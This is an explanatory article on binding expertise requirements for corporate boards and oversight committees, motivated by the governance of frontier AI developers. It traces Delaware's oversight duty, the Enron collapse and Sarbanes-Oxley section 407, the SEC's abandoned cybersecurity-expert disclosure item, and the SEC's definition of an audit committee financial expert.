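# Mandatory expertise requirements for the boards and oversight committees of AI developers, and the governance failures behind such rules

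## What an expertise requirement is and whom it binds

An expertise requirement is a binding rule that requires an oversight body to include, or consist of, people with specified knowledge or experience. The body may be a company's board of directors, a committee of that board, or a separate panel, such as one that reviews a hospital's experiments on patients. Lawmakers, regulators and courts have introduced such rules in accounting, banking, aviation, medical research and nuclear power, often after a failure that the existing overseers missed or did not understand. The rule normally binds the organisation, which must find and appoint the expert. The expert then has much the same duties as any other member.

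The question of expertise arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their boards oversee systems whose behaviour even specialists struggle to explain. Giunta and Suvanto's *Board Oversight of AI* adds that corporate directors in general have had little education in AI.

### Boards, managers and committees

A company's board of directors holds final authority over its affairs. Many large American companies are incorporated in the US state of Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the business or directs those who do, and in a large company it almost always does the latter. The board appoints, pays and, if necessary, dismisses the chief executive, approves mergers and other major decisions, and checks on the managers who run the company from day to day. Giunta and Suvanto cite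 the boardroom rule of thumb "Noses In, Fingers Out", meaning that directors ask about the main risks but leave operations to the managers.

Some directors are managers themselves. Others are independent directors, who have no employment, business or family tie to the company that could sway their judgement. They usually serve part-time, alongside another career or after one.

A board can delegate part of its work to a committee. In Delaware a committee consists of one or more directors and can use almost all of the board's powers, as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws (its internal rules) allow. It cannot change the bylaws, or approve a merger or any other matter that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. The most familiar kind is the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. A safety committee is a committee of directors that oversees the safety of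 a company's products or models. Some safety committees may be able to stop a product launch, while others can only advise the full board.

Delaware's statute requires only that a director be a natural person, who need not own shares. A company can set further qualifications in its founding charter or bylaws, so it can adopt an expertise requirement without new legislation and later remove it by amending the same document.

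Part-time directors know mostly what managers tell them. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026), which draws on S&P 500 companies' filings and surveys of practitioners, finds that a typical board has about ten members and meets about eight times a year. Before a meeting, directors of a large company receive hundreds of dense pages. Managers prepare most of this material, so they choose which test results to include and how prominently to present them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board 3.0* (2019) treats this dependence as a design defect of the modern board, which relies on part-time independent directors to monitor managers and leaves them "thinly informed, under-resourced". An expert director gets the same papers as everyone else, but may be able to notice that a particular report is missing and ask for it by name.

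### The oversight duty

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Delaware's courts have derived an oversight duty from these. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for monitoring serious risks, and they must respond to its warnings.

The duty goes back to a case about Caremark, a health-care company that came under federal investigation for its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In August 1994, just after a grand jury first indicted the company, shareholders brought a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf) against its directors for failing to supervise the staff. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines and reimbursements came to about $250 million. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and used the opinion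 to restate the law. He read narrowly a 1963 Delaware decision that had seemed to excuse directors who had no cause for suspicion, and held that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that brings important facts to directors in time. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgement, and directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Caremark's directors easily passed this test. Allen admitted that the test is hard for shareholders to meet, but thought that it probably served them anyway, because it makes qualified people more willing to join boards.

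In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, for allegedly failing to oversee food safety before an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people. By the account of the shareholder who sued, who had obtained the board's minutes, the company received ten positive listeria tests during 2014 and managers knew of them, yet that year's minutes record no discussion of listeria. The directors heard nothing about sanitation except that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to pass on key safety reports.

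Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed federal and state food rules and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine rejected both points, because compliance by managers does not show that the board itself was monitoring anything, and every company's board discusses some operational matter at every meeting. Food safety was "mission critical" for a business that sold ice cream, and a board that makes no effort to stay informed about such a matter has not acted in good faith. The ruling did not establish that the shareholder's account was true, since the court had to draw all reasonable inferences in his favour at that stage. The case did not go to trial until 2026. Just after the trial closed, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still said the directors would very probably win.

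Neither ruling obliges a board to appoint a food scientist or a health-care lawyer. The duty is to make an effort, which directors can do without any technical knowledge. As Strine noted, shareholders usually lose these cases because the board did have a relevant committee, a regular schedule of reports or an outside auditor. The settlement that Allen approved created a compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, and required it to meet at least four times a year, but set no qualifications for its members.

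Delaware's statute likewise protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on outside advisers whom they reasonably believe to be experts and whom the company chose with reasonable care. The ordinary legal remedy for a director's ignorance is therefore to consult someone who knows the subject. An expertise requirement goes further by giving such a person a vote. The difference matters most when managers choose the adviser, or when nobody on the board can tell good advice from bad.

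Recent case law has kept oversight claims against directors hard to win. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against directors of the aircraft maker Boeing. Under the standard, as summarised by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), even gross negligence is not enough, because directors must know that they are failing in their duties. A director who tries to follow a safety report but misunderstands it is not liable on that ground. Nobody yet knows how the courts will apply the standard to AI. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

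Allen took his reason for this leniency from a 1924 opinion by the federal judge Learned Hand, about a director whose experience suited him poorly to the job. "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors," Hand wrote. The shareholders had elected this director and could hardly complain later about shortcomings that had not stopped them from choosing him. That argument is good when shareholders bear the loss, but much weaker when the loss falls on people who never had a vote, such as Blue Bell's customers. The case for a separate rule on expertise is strongest in those situations.

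### Five forms of requirement

The forms differ mainly in how much they leave to the organisation's own judgement.

A disclose-or-explain rule lets a company go without an expert if it publicly says so and explains why. The US rule on the audit committee financial expert, a director on that committee with defined accounting knowledge, works this way. Because a company can comply without appointing an expert, the rule's force depends on whether investors object to the admission or directors are embarrassed to make it.

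A reserved seat is a place on a board or committee that only a person with stated qualifications may fill. The company must find someone who qualifies, and most of the difficulty is in defining the qualifications. Nearly any experienced executive can meet a loose definition, but a tight one may leave only a handful of candidates, several of whom work for competitors.

A collective competence standard requires a board's members to cover the necessary fields between them. It is common in banking, where one person is unlikely to know credit, trading risk, technology and law equally well. Regulators enforce it partly through fit-and-proper assessments, which check a person's competence and character before or after appointment. The drawback is that a board can appear to cover every field while nobody on it is clearly answerable for a particular field.

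An order or settlement binds a single company, usually after that company has failed. Its drafters can name the exact experience the board lacked, which the drafters of a general rule can seldom do. It does not bind competitors with the same weakness.

A composition rule sets the mix of backgrounds on a committee. It requires experts but often requires non-specialists too, which limits how far the experts can dominate. Committees that review research on human subjects are the standard example. The reasoning is that scientists can judge whether a study is sound but may be too close to the work to judge the burden on participants.

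Individual rules vary, but the usual pattern is this:

| Form | Who defines the expert | Who checks | What follows if the expert is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose-or-explain rule | The rule lists the attributes; the board decides whether a director has them | Investors, who read the disclosure; the regulator can act on a missing or false one | The company publishes its reason and is otherwise free to carry on |
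| Reserved seat | A statute, regulation or stock-exchange rule | The board or other appointing body, then the regulator or exchange | The company is in breach until it fills the seat |
| Collective competence | The law names the fields; the regulator's guidance adds detail | The company first, then the regulator | The regulator can object to a candidate or demand changes to the board |
| Order or settlement | The text that the parties agreed or the authority imposed | The agency, the court or a monitor whom the text names | The company is in breach, and the other side can seek enforcement |
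| Composition rule | A regulation that names backgrounds, including non-specialist ones | The institution that appoints the committee, then the regulator | The committee may be unable to give a valid approval |

The column on checking matters most when comparing real rules. Under a disclose-or-explain rule, directors decide whether a colleague is an expert, possibly with no outside check. In a fit-and-proper assessment, a regulator reviews the candidate's record and can object.

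A Delaware decision arguably held an expert director to a higher standard than the rest of the board, which *Expert Directors* (Edwards, 2019) counts as a roadblock. If specialists expect more blame than their colleagues for the same vote, some of the best will decline the seat.

### Expertise, independence, power and training

A body can meet any of these requirements and still oversee badly, because knowledge is only one of the things that it needs.

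Expertise is also distinct from independence. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) give the usual reasoning that a director without ties to the chief executive can assess that person's proposals with some detachment, and so can monitor more vigilantly. The people who know an industry best often lack this detachment because they have usually made their careers in it. Blue Bell had a director, W.J. Rankin, who had been the company's finance chief for most of three decades and surely knew its business. The chief executive's father had hired him, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Strine found reason to doubt that Rankin could decide impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive. Directors with no ties and no grasp of the subject are at least as easy to find. A company could meet a rule that requires only expertise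 by appointing an insider, which is why Edwards discusses how to add expertise without reducing independence.

Legal power to act is separate from expertise. A committee of specialists can do only what the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, and an advisory panel outside the board may have no formal authority. Delaware law lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others, so an expert's vote may count for more or less than a colleague's. Shareholders can usually remove a director without giving a reason, so a shareholder who controls the votes can remove an expert who objects too often.

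Director training is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to mistake for expertise. Giunta and Suvanto recommend that companies set up AI training programmes and track who completes them. Such courses can teach directors the vocabulary and some of the right questions, but not the experience of having run a safety test or investigated an accident, and a board can satisfy a training rule without replacing any members. Training also takes time that directors lack. In interviews with board members, Shapira and colleagues found that overloaded directors lose the motivation to learn about unfamiliar issues. They regard the board's shared attention as the real constraint on its work, scarcer than information or any one director's capacity. If they are right, an expert director helps only when the rest of the board makes time to listen.

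## How a failure becomes a rule, and why some failures do not

The best-known American rule on expert directors is section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the disclose-or-explain rule on audit committee financial experts. Congress passed it in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. Senate investigators who interviewed Enron's directors concluded that they had understood the accounts, though the rule might suggest otherwise. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies in the United States, proposed a weaker rule about directors' knowledge of cybersecurity, then abandoned it.

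### From Enron to section 407

Enron was the country's seventh-largest public company, with revenues of over $100 billion. The fullest account of its directors' part in the collapse is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). During the 1990s Enron built a business trading energy contracts, which needed large lines of credit and therefore a good credit rating. To protect the rating, managers moved billions of dollars of assets to affiliates that did not appear in Enron's accounts. By October 2000 these affiliates held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets. Some were partnerships known as LJM, which the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran with the board's approval and which made him millions. The press exposed the partnerships in October 2001. Enron then cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion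 to correct its accounting for a set of deals called the Raptors, and on December 2 it declared bankruptcy.

Nineteen congressional committees and subcommittees held hearings on Enron and financial reporting, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Race to Restore Confidence*. A remedy for weak audit committees was already available. In 1999 the Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees, sponsored by the main stock exchanges, had made ten recommendations. It advised that every public company should have an audit committee with a formal charter and independent, "financially literate" members, at least one of whom should have expertise in accounting or financial management.

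The exchanges turned much of this into listing rules by the end of that year. The New York Stock Exchange, where Enron's shares traded, required at least one audit committee member to have accounting or related financial management expertise, and let each board decide who qualified. So Enron was already subject to an expertise requirement when it collapsed, and its audit committee easily met the requirement.

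The House of Representatives acted first, passing a bill from the Republican Michael Oxley on April 24, 2002, by 334 votes to 90. The accounting profession supported the bill, but critics thought it was too weak. The Senate's version depended on a chance event in 2001, when Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave the Democrats a majority. As a result, Paul Sarbanes replaced Phil Gramm as chairman of the Banking Committee. Gramm championed deregulation, and his wife, Wendy, sat on Enron's board and its audit committee.

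Sarbanes's staff held ten hearings with 39 witnesses, but in May they had to cancel the committee's vote on the bill because they lacked the support to pass it. They then won over Mike Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only accountant, who obtained concessions on the confidentiality of inspections and disciplinary cases against audit firms. In June the committee approved the bill 17 to 4. But the Senate's leaders could find no time to debate it before September, and its supporters feared that by then the stock market would recover and public anger would fade.

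On June 25 the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its 2001 earnings by more than $3.8 billion. Its managers had recorded an ordinary expense as a long-term investment, which spread the cost over later years and inflated current profit. Asare, Cunningham and Wright (2007) recount in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that neither the audit committee nor the outside auditors had noticed. When Terry Haines, Oxley's chief counsel, heard the news, he realised that the House side had lost its bargaining power.

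The Senate debated the bill from July 8 to 15 and passed it 97 to 0. Share prices were falling fast by then, and in the third week of July the Dow Jones index stood nearly 24 percent below its level on the day of the House vote. The two chambers settled on a text that was mostly the Senate's, and on July 25 the House approved it 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed it five days later.

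Section 407 was in one respect less strict than the existing New York Stock Exchange rule, which required a listed company to have an expert. Under section 407, a company can go without one if it explains why. The Act did add a stricter definition of an expert, which Congress outlined and left the SEC to complete.

### What Enron's directors knew

The Senate's investigators issued more than 50 subpoenas, collected over a million pages of documents and interviewed thirteen past and present Enron directors for three to eight hours each. They found the directors had "considerable expertise in accounting, derivatives, and structured finance". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Lord Wakeham, a British politician on the committee, also had formal accounting training and professional experience. The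 investigators thought only one of the committee's six members in 2001, the physician John Mendelsohn, had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

The directors also had repeated warnings. In February 1999 the audit committee heard that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits" and were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. The board approved Fastow's partnerships three times in 1999 and 2000, although they put him on both sides of deals with Enron. Directors learned that the partnerships had produced over $2 billion in funds for Enron in six months, and that revenue had risen from $40 billion to $100 billion in a year. Apparently no director questioned these figures. In April 2001 they heard that 64 percent of the company's investments were "troubled" or performing below expectations. At the October meeting they heard about an anonymous employee's warning letter and an $800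 million charge, but left believing that the company was on track.

On this evidence the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the board "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. It attributed this more to the directors' habits and interests than to gaps in their knowledge. The board normally met five times a year, and committee meetings lasted an hour or two. Votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could recall only two dissents in many years. They dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without managers present. Several were close friends of the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and some had financial ties to the company. Each received about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies.

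All this greatly weakens the claim that a lack of expertise caused Enron's failure. If section 407 had been in force in 2000, Enron would have named Jaedicke as its expert and continued as before.

The evidence still does not rule out ignorance. The directors told the Subcommittee that the collapse had surprised them as much as anyone. The investigators judged the directors' expertise from interviews and careers, without testing whether any of them could have explained the Raptors. A professor who knew accounting principles well might not have understood a chain of hedges between linked companies. The directors could also rely on the opinion of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had advocated the accounting method for the Raptors that it later decided was wrong. Asare and colleagues leave the question open for the whole run of scandals, including WorldCom, writing that audit committees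 and auditors either "could not identify the deception vehicles" or looked away. An expertise requirement helps directors recognize fraud but does very little to stop them from ignoring it.

The Subcommittee nonetheless recommended that the SEC and the exchanges require the chair of every audit committee to have financial management or accounting expertise. Enron already had such a chair. The proposal may be sound as general practice, but it does not follow from the Subcommittee's findings, and it resembles the Blue Ribbon recommendations summarised in the same report. It also had little influence on the bill, since the report appeared on July 8, the day the floor debate opened and weeks after the Banking Committee had approved its text.

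### The dispute over laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks this loose fit between failure and remedy is typical of laws made in a crisis. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) starts from the political science idea of a "policy window". A window opens when the public mood shifts, elected officials change, or a dramatic event focuses attention. People who have long promoted a proposal then present it as the answer to the current problem. Two of these conditions were present in 2002. The scandals focused attention, and the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 percent in June 2001 to 20 percent a year later, according to Gallup's polls.

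The proposal does not need to be closely related to the failure. Romano's most striking example is the campaign finance law of 2002, which had stalled before Enron's collapse and passed after it, although nobody alleged that Enron's political donations had helped ruin the company.

Second, she argues that Congress ignored the evidence. The Act requires every listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, a condensed version of the article, Romano (2005) counts sixteen studies of this measure. Ten found that full independence improved neither company performance nor the honesty of the accounts, and one gave inconsistent results. Those findings were available while Congress deliberated, yet hardly anyone in either chamber discussed them, and nobody in the House debate mentioned the independence of audit committees. In ordinary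 times the business lobby and the accounting profession would have pointed to such studies, but Enron and Andersen had discredited both.

Romano adds that a bad law passed in a crisis is hard to undo. In later work she notes that changing the Act would in practice take 60 votes in the Senate, so its critics had to settle for persuading the SEC to apply it less strictly.

Section 407 holds up rather well against this critique. Romano criticizes four provisions that dictate how a company must behave: full independence of the audit committee, the ban on auditors selling consulting services to the companies they audit, the ban on loans to executives, and the requirement that executives certify the accounts. She would have preferred Congress to write such provisions as disclosure rules, the traditional method of federal securities law, and section 407 is a disclosure rule. She also reports that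 a few studies found better performance where a director had financial expertise, and that expertise mattered more than full independence to the quality of the accounts. Congress had therefore required independence but left expertise optional, even though the evidence for expertise was somewhat stronger. Romano warns against relying on those studies, because well-run companies may simply be more likely to appoint experts.

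John Coates of Harvard Law School defends the Act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He argues that its main purpose was to repair the auditing of public companies, which by general agreement had been working badly and getting worse, and that the Act, though imperfect, would probably bring net benefits in the long run. He considers the new public board that oversees auditors its most important part. A later review of more than 120 papers, *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), found that the Act and its institutions had outlasted severe criticism. The SEC Historical Society rejects the charge of haste. Congress drafted and passed the Act in less than six months, but the Society says the contents reflected thirty years of conclusions by congressional committees and expert panels.

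These replies only partly answer Romano's argument. She expressly excludes the new auditing regulator from her critique, while Coates's defence centres on it. Both could be right if Congress created a useful regulator and attached some poorly supported rules about company boards to the same bill. The Act's survival proves little either way, because repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate. The economist Oliver Hart sides with Romano on how the law came about. In *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009), he suggests that regulation often answers the public's need for action in a crisis more than any sound principle, and he sees the same pattern in the financial crisis that followed.

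Both camps agree that the ideas were old. The Historical Society treats their age as a sign of long deliberation, while Romano takes it as evidence that their promoters had been waiting for an opening. An old proposal may have been tested for years or not at all, so each one has to be checked separately. For the financial expert provision, Congress in 2002 could draw on one panel's recommendation, a listing rule less than three years old and a little academic work. This support was thin, but it favored the provision.

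### The cybersecurity rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed disclosure rules on cybersecurity. Its economic case rested on a general rise in breaches disclosed by public companies, from 28 in 2011 to 144 in 2019. In 2020 companies took an average of 44 days to discover a breach and another 53 to disclose it. Most of the proposed rules dealt with reporting breaches and describing defences. One item, 407(j), would have required a company with a director who had cybersecurity expertise to name that director and describe the expertise in its annual report and before votes on directors.

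This was a mild demand, since a company without such a director would not have had to explain why or even admit the gap, though the SEC asked for views on whether it should. The proposal also left "expertise" undefined because, the SEC said, the word covers many different skills and tasks. It listed some signs for boards to consider, such as experience as a security officer or auditor, a degree or certificate in the field, or knowledge of incident handling. WilmerHale's client note *SEC Proposes New Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2022) contrasts this open list with the set criteria for financial experts. The proposal also included a safe harbour, a clause stating that the named director would have no greater duties or liability than any other director.

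The SEC's commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to one (Tonkovic, 2022, *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies*). Hester Peirce, who dissented, objected that the governance items read like a list of how companies should run their security programmes.

Companies, investors and trade groups then commented. The SEC cites eleven supporting letters in the final rule's discussion of item 407(j). They came from investors such as the California pension fund CalPERS, academics, and bodies that train or certify security professionals, which stood to gain from demand for such professionals. One investor group wrote that shareholders needed the information to vote sensibly on directors.

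The SEC cites 35 opposing letters for the argument that cybersecurity does not differ in kind from other risks that directors oversee without technical training. The signatories included accounting firms and their professional bodies, banks, manufacturers, Microsoft and the New York Stock Exchange. The American Bar Association argued in its letter that directors need broad oversight skills more than mastery of one subject because the range of risks they face keeps changing.

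Many opponents expected the rule to work as a quota in practice, because companies would feel pressure to appoint a cybersecurity expert. They wrote that there were too few such experts and that smaller companies would struggle most. One opponent predicted less diverse boards, because the degrees and certificates that mark someone as an expert are expensive. Another feared that companies would pay for the director out of their budget for cyber defences. Several warned that hackers or foreign governments might target anyone publicly named as the board's expert.

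Some supporters also worried about the supply of experts. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) asked the SEC to phase the rules in for smaller companies because some would first have to build up the expertise. Supporters and opponents agreed on the safe harbour because they thought specialists would decline to serve without it.

The SEC adopted the package in July 2023 by three votes to two, after more than 150 submissions, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Finalizes New Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*. The commissioners dropped Item 407(j), saying opponents had persuaded them that managers design and run most of a company's security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee that work well, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters". They added that a director's expertise might not matter to investors in every company, and that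 a company that considered it essential would probably mention it anyway.

The final rule kept the idea of disclosing expertise but applied it to managers instead of directors. A company must describe how its board oversees cybersecurity and learns of the risks, and should consider disclosing the relevant expertise of the managers responsible. As under Delaware law, the board can leave technical knowledge to officers and advisers.

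### Four conditions compared

An expertise requirement seems likely when an official inquiry has blamed a failure on ignorance, a workable definition of an expert already exists, enough people meet it, and some agency has the power to act. The two American cases compare as follows.

| Condition | Financial experts, 2001–2002 | Cybersecurity experts, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An inquiry that names ignorance as a cause | The Senate's investigators found that Enron's directors knew about the risks | The SEC argued from breach counts, reporting delays and surveys |
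| A ready definition of the expert | The Blue Ribbon wording and the exchanges' rules, built on established accounting careers | An open list of possible signs |
| A supply of candidates | Plentiful: auditors, finance chiefs, accounting academics | Disputed; opponents said there were too few |
| An agency with power to act | The SEC, on orders from Congress | The SEC, on its own initiative |

A failure can lead to an expertise rule even if no inquiry has blamed it on directors' ignorance. Congress legislated after Enron without such a finding, and the inquiry that examined Enron's board most closely found evidence against that explanation. A large enough scandal may be sufficient, because people readily assume that directors who missed something so big cannot have understood it.

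Whether the expert can be defined separates the cases much better. Accounting has licences, job titles and a common body of rules, so a drafter can describe an expert in a paragraph. In 2023 the SEC declined to define even "cybersecurity", noting that the industry had not agreed on a meaning and that any definition in a regulation could soon be outdated. Two commenters had asked it to define the expert. One of them, the certification body ISC2, wanted to require professional certification, which would have settled the definition but tied the rule to the products of certifying bodies.

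The number of qualified candidates depends partly on how expertise is defined. A board that could rely on "knowledge, skills, or other background" would have had a far larger pool than one that needed a former security chief. The shortage of experts was therefore a weaker objection than the number of letters suggests. It would have been a strong objection to a reserved seat, but this rule let companies say nothing, so the objection depended entirely on the prediction that investors would punish companies for their silence.

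The SEC's powers were formally similar in 2002 and 2022. Federal law lets it require disclosures about directors but gives it less authority over how companies organise their boards. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's attempt to regulate shareholders' voting rights through the stock exchanges. In 2002 Congress had told the SEC to write a rule on financial experts, but in 2022 the SEC was acting on its own initiative, so it could drop the item once the comments had changed the commissioners' minds.

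The four conditions also omit the strength of the opposition, which Romano's account includes. The accounting profession had lost most of its influence by July 2002 but had recovered it by 2022, when its firms and associations wrote some of the 35 letters. No single collapse had silenced the objectors this time, and their arguments, some of them good, got a proper hearing. Two cases are too few to show how much the cybersecurity proposal failed because it lacked a definition and how much because of ordinary lobbying. The burden of the rule can hardly be the reason, since the failed proposal required less than the one that passed.

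### Failures that led to no rule

Tracing existing rules back to their origins reveals a failure behind most of them, but it doesn't show how often failures lead to rules, because this method omits the failures that led to none. The bank failures of 2008 and the crashes of two Boeing airliners, like Enron, are in the sample because they led to requirements about directors' expertise. The omitted failures may have had all the same features.

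American accounting before Enron is partial evidence that a ready definition and a supply of experts are not enough to produce a statute. Between 1997 and 2001 Waste Management, Cendant, Sunbeam, Rite Aid, MicroStrategy and Lucent all had serious accounting failures or corrected their published earnings, and between them they had employed all five of the largest audit firms. By the end of 1999 a definition of a financial expert existed, candidates were plentiful and the SEC was eager to act on auditing. The exchanges changed their listing rules, but Congress passed no law. In 2000 it rebuffed the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, when he tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. The law that followed Enron may therefore owe more to the size of the losses, the falling stock market and the approaching election.

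The same bias can distort the diagnosis of a failure. In 1999 the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private accounting body, published a study of 200 cases of fraud at public companies. It found boards "dominated by insiders" and audit committees that rarely met. Because the sample included only frauds, it cannot show whether honest companies had better committees. Similarly, a list of boards that failed for lack of an expert cannot show how many boards did well without one, or how many failed despite having an expert as chair, such as an accounting professor.

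Adding abandoned proposals to the sample helps, but it captures only those that got far enough to leave a record. The cybersecurity item is easy to study because American agencies must publish their proposals and answer the comments they receive. If an official had dropped the idea before publication, or if nobody had thought of it after a large breach, there would be no comment letters to count.

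## Who counts as a financial expert under US law and its counterparts

Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is only a few sentences long and leaves the SEC to define a "financial expert". Congress did say where to start. The codified text, OpenJurist's *15 USC 7265*, tells the SEC to consider whether a person has four attributes, gained through education and experience as an accountant, auditor, finance chief or chief accountant, or in a similar job:

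- an understanding of financial statements and of generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules;
- experience in preparing or auditing the statements of "generally comparable" companies, and in applying the principles to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience with internal accounting controls;
- an understanding of what an audit committee does.

Estimates, accruals and reserves are the accounting entries that depend most on judgement, for example about how many customers will fail to pay or what future warranty claims will cost. Managers can use them to make profits look better than they are, so a director who oversees the accounts needs to know how these entries work.

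### The draft of October 2002

The SEC's first version turned everything Congress had asked it to consider into a condition. An expert needed direct experience preparing or auditing financial statements that raised accounting issues comparable to the company's own, and experience applying accounting principles to comparable estimates and reserves. The experience had to come from one of the listed jobs or a similar one, at a company that was filing reports with the SEC at the time, so years as finance chief of a private firm did not count. A board could accept someone with a different career if it judged the person's expertise to be similar, but it had to publish its reasons, and the person still needed every required attribute.

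The draft gave boards ten factors to weigh, including degrees, professional licences and past service on audit committees, but no particular number of them was enough to qualify someone as an expert. The SEC considered and rejected a bright-line test, such as a set number of years in a finance job, because a more complicated business needs a more knowledgeable expert. It also warned that some directors who counted as experts under the stock exchanges' rules might not meet the new definition.

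More than 200 letters arrived about the package of rules that included this draft, and the definition drew more comment than any other topic. Most who commented on it thought it was too narrow. Small companies expected to struggle to attract anyone who qualified, and some companies said their audit committees were exemplary but had no member who would qualify. Insurers and oil companies had a further difficulty because their reserves follow unusual rules, and most of the few people who know those rules have ties to a competitor. Other commenters argued that an audit committee does not need its own expert, because it oversees the accounts rather than preparing them and can hire an accountant when it needs one.

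### The final rule of January 2003

The SEC (2003) gave way on most of these points in its final rule. It also changed the title to "audit committee financial expert", because many people with deep financial knowledge, such as experienced investors, know less about accounting.

| Attribute | Draft, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
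| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience of applying the principles to items comparable to the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Work on financial statements | Experience of preparing or auditing statements that raise comparable issues | Experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements of comparable breadth and complexity, or of actively supervising people who do |
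| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
| Audit committee functions | Understanding | Understanding |

A candidate can acquire these five attributes by any one or more of four routes:

1. education and experience as a finance chief, chief accountant, controller, public accountant or auditor, or in a similar job;
2. experience of actively supervising someone in such a job;
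3. experience of overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate financial statements, as officials who regulate banks and insurers do;
4. other relevant experience.

The fourth route is so broad that the list excludes almost no one except people who have only studied the subject. The attributes are therefore what mostly limits who qualifies, and the SEC refused to relax them further. Some commenters noted that Congress only told it to "consider" the attributes, and proposed that an expert should need just some of them. Others wanted a committee to qualify if its members had all five between them. The SEC replied that Congress obviously thought each attribute important, and that the statute refers to "at least one member" who is an expert, so a committee can't qualify on its members' combined expertise.

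Under the final rule's broader definition, an expert need never have prepared or audited accounts or worked with internal controls, although Congress had named such experience. The SEC argued that a committee member's main task is to ask managers and auditors the right questions, and that analysts and investors read accounts sceptically for a living. That is a fair description of the committee's work, but someone who has only read finished accounts has seen less of the choices that went into them, and manipulation usually starts with those choices.

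### The board's decision and what it must publish

The whole board decides whether a member qualifies. The SEC thought that managers should not choose, because they prepare the statements that the committee reviews, and that the committee's members should not assess themselves. It expected courts to review the board's choice under ordinary state law, including the business judgement rule, under which judges generally defer to decisions that directors make in good faith and with proper information.

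The board has some discretion in deciding who qualifies as an expert, but it cannot choose someone just because they were an auditor or finance chief, or because they served on an audit committee. It must also consider the person's integrity, including any disciplinary record.

If the board has found an expert, the company must name that person in its annual report and state whether he or she is independent. If the board has not found one, the company must say so and explain why. The SEC does not allow a company to decline to decide, to list every member's qualifications and leave readers to judge, or to deny having an expert when its board has concluded that a member is one. A company without an expert may add that its members collectively have the required attributes. If an expert qualified by the fourth route, the company must briefly list that person's relevant experience.

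Many commenters opposed publishing the name because fear of extra liability might deter good candidates. The SEC kept the name, dropped a plan to make companies disclose how many experts they had, and added a safe harbour with three parts:

- The designation does not make the director an "expert" for any other legal purpose. The main concern was section 11 of the Securities Act, which governs liability for errors in the documents that a company files to sell shares.
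- It places no greater duties or liability on the director than other members of the committee and board bear.
- It does not reduce anyone else's duties, so colleagues cannot leave the accounts to the expert.

This protects the director from liability based on the label, but may not protect them from liability based on what they knew. A court can consider what a former auditor understood about a suspicious accounting entry without relying on the designation. The SEC wrote that it believed the same protection should apply under state law, but state courts decide what directors owe their shareholders.

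### The listing standards underneath

Section 407 is stronger in practice than it looks in isolation, because most large companies also have to meet stock exchange rules. When the SEC wrote its draft, both main exchanges already reserved an audit committee seat for someone with financial expertise. The New York Stock Exchange let the company's board define that expertise, and Enron had filled the seat easily. Nasdaq required past employment in finance or accounting, a professional certificate in accounting, or a comparable background that showed "financial sophistication". It accepted, for example, anyone who had been a chief executive, finance chief or other senior officer responsible for overseeing finance. Both exchanges also expected every other member of the committee to be able to read a balance sheet, or to learn soon.

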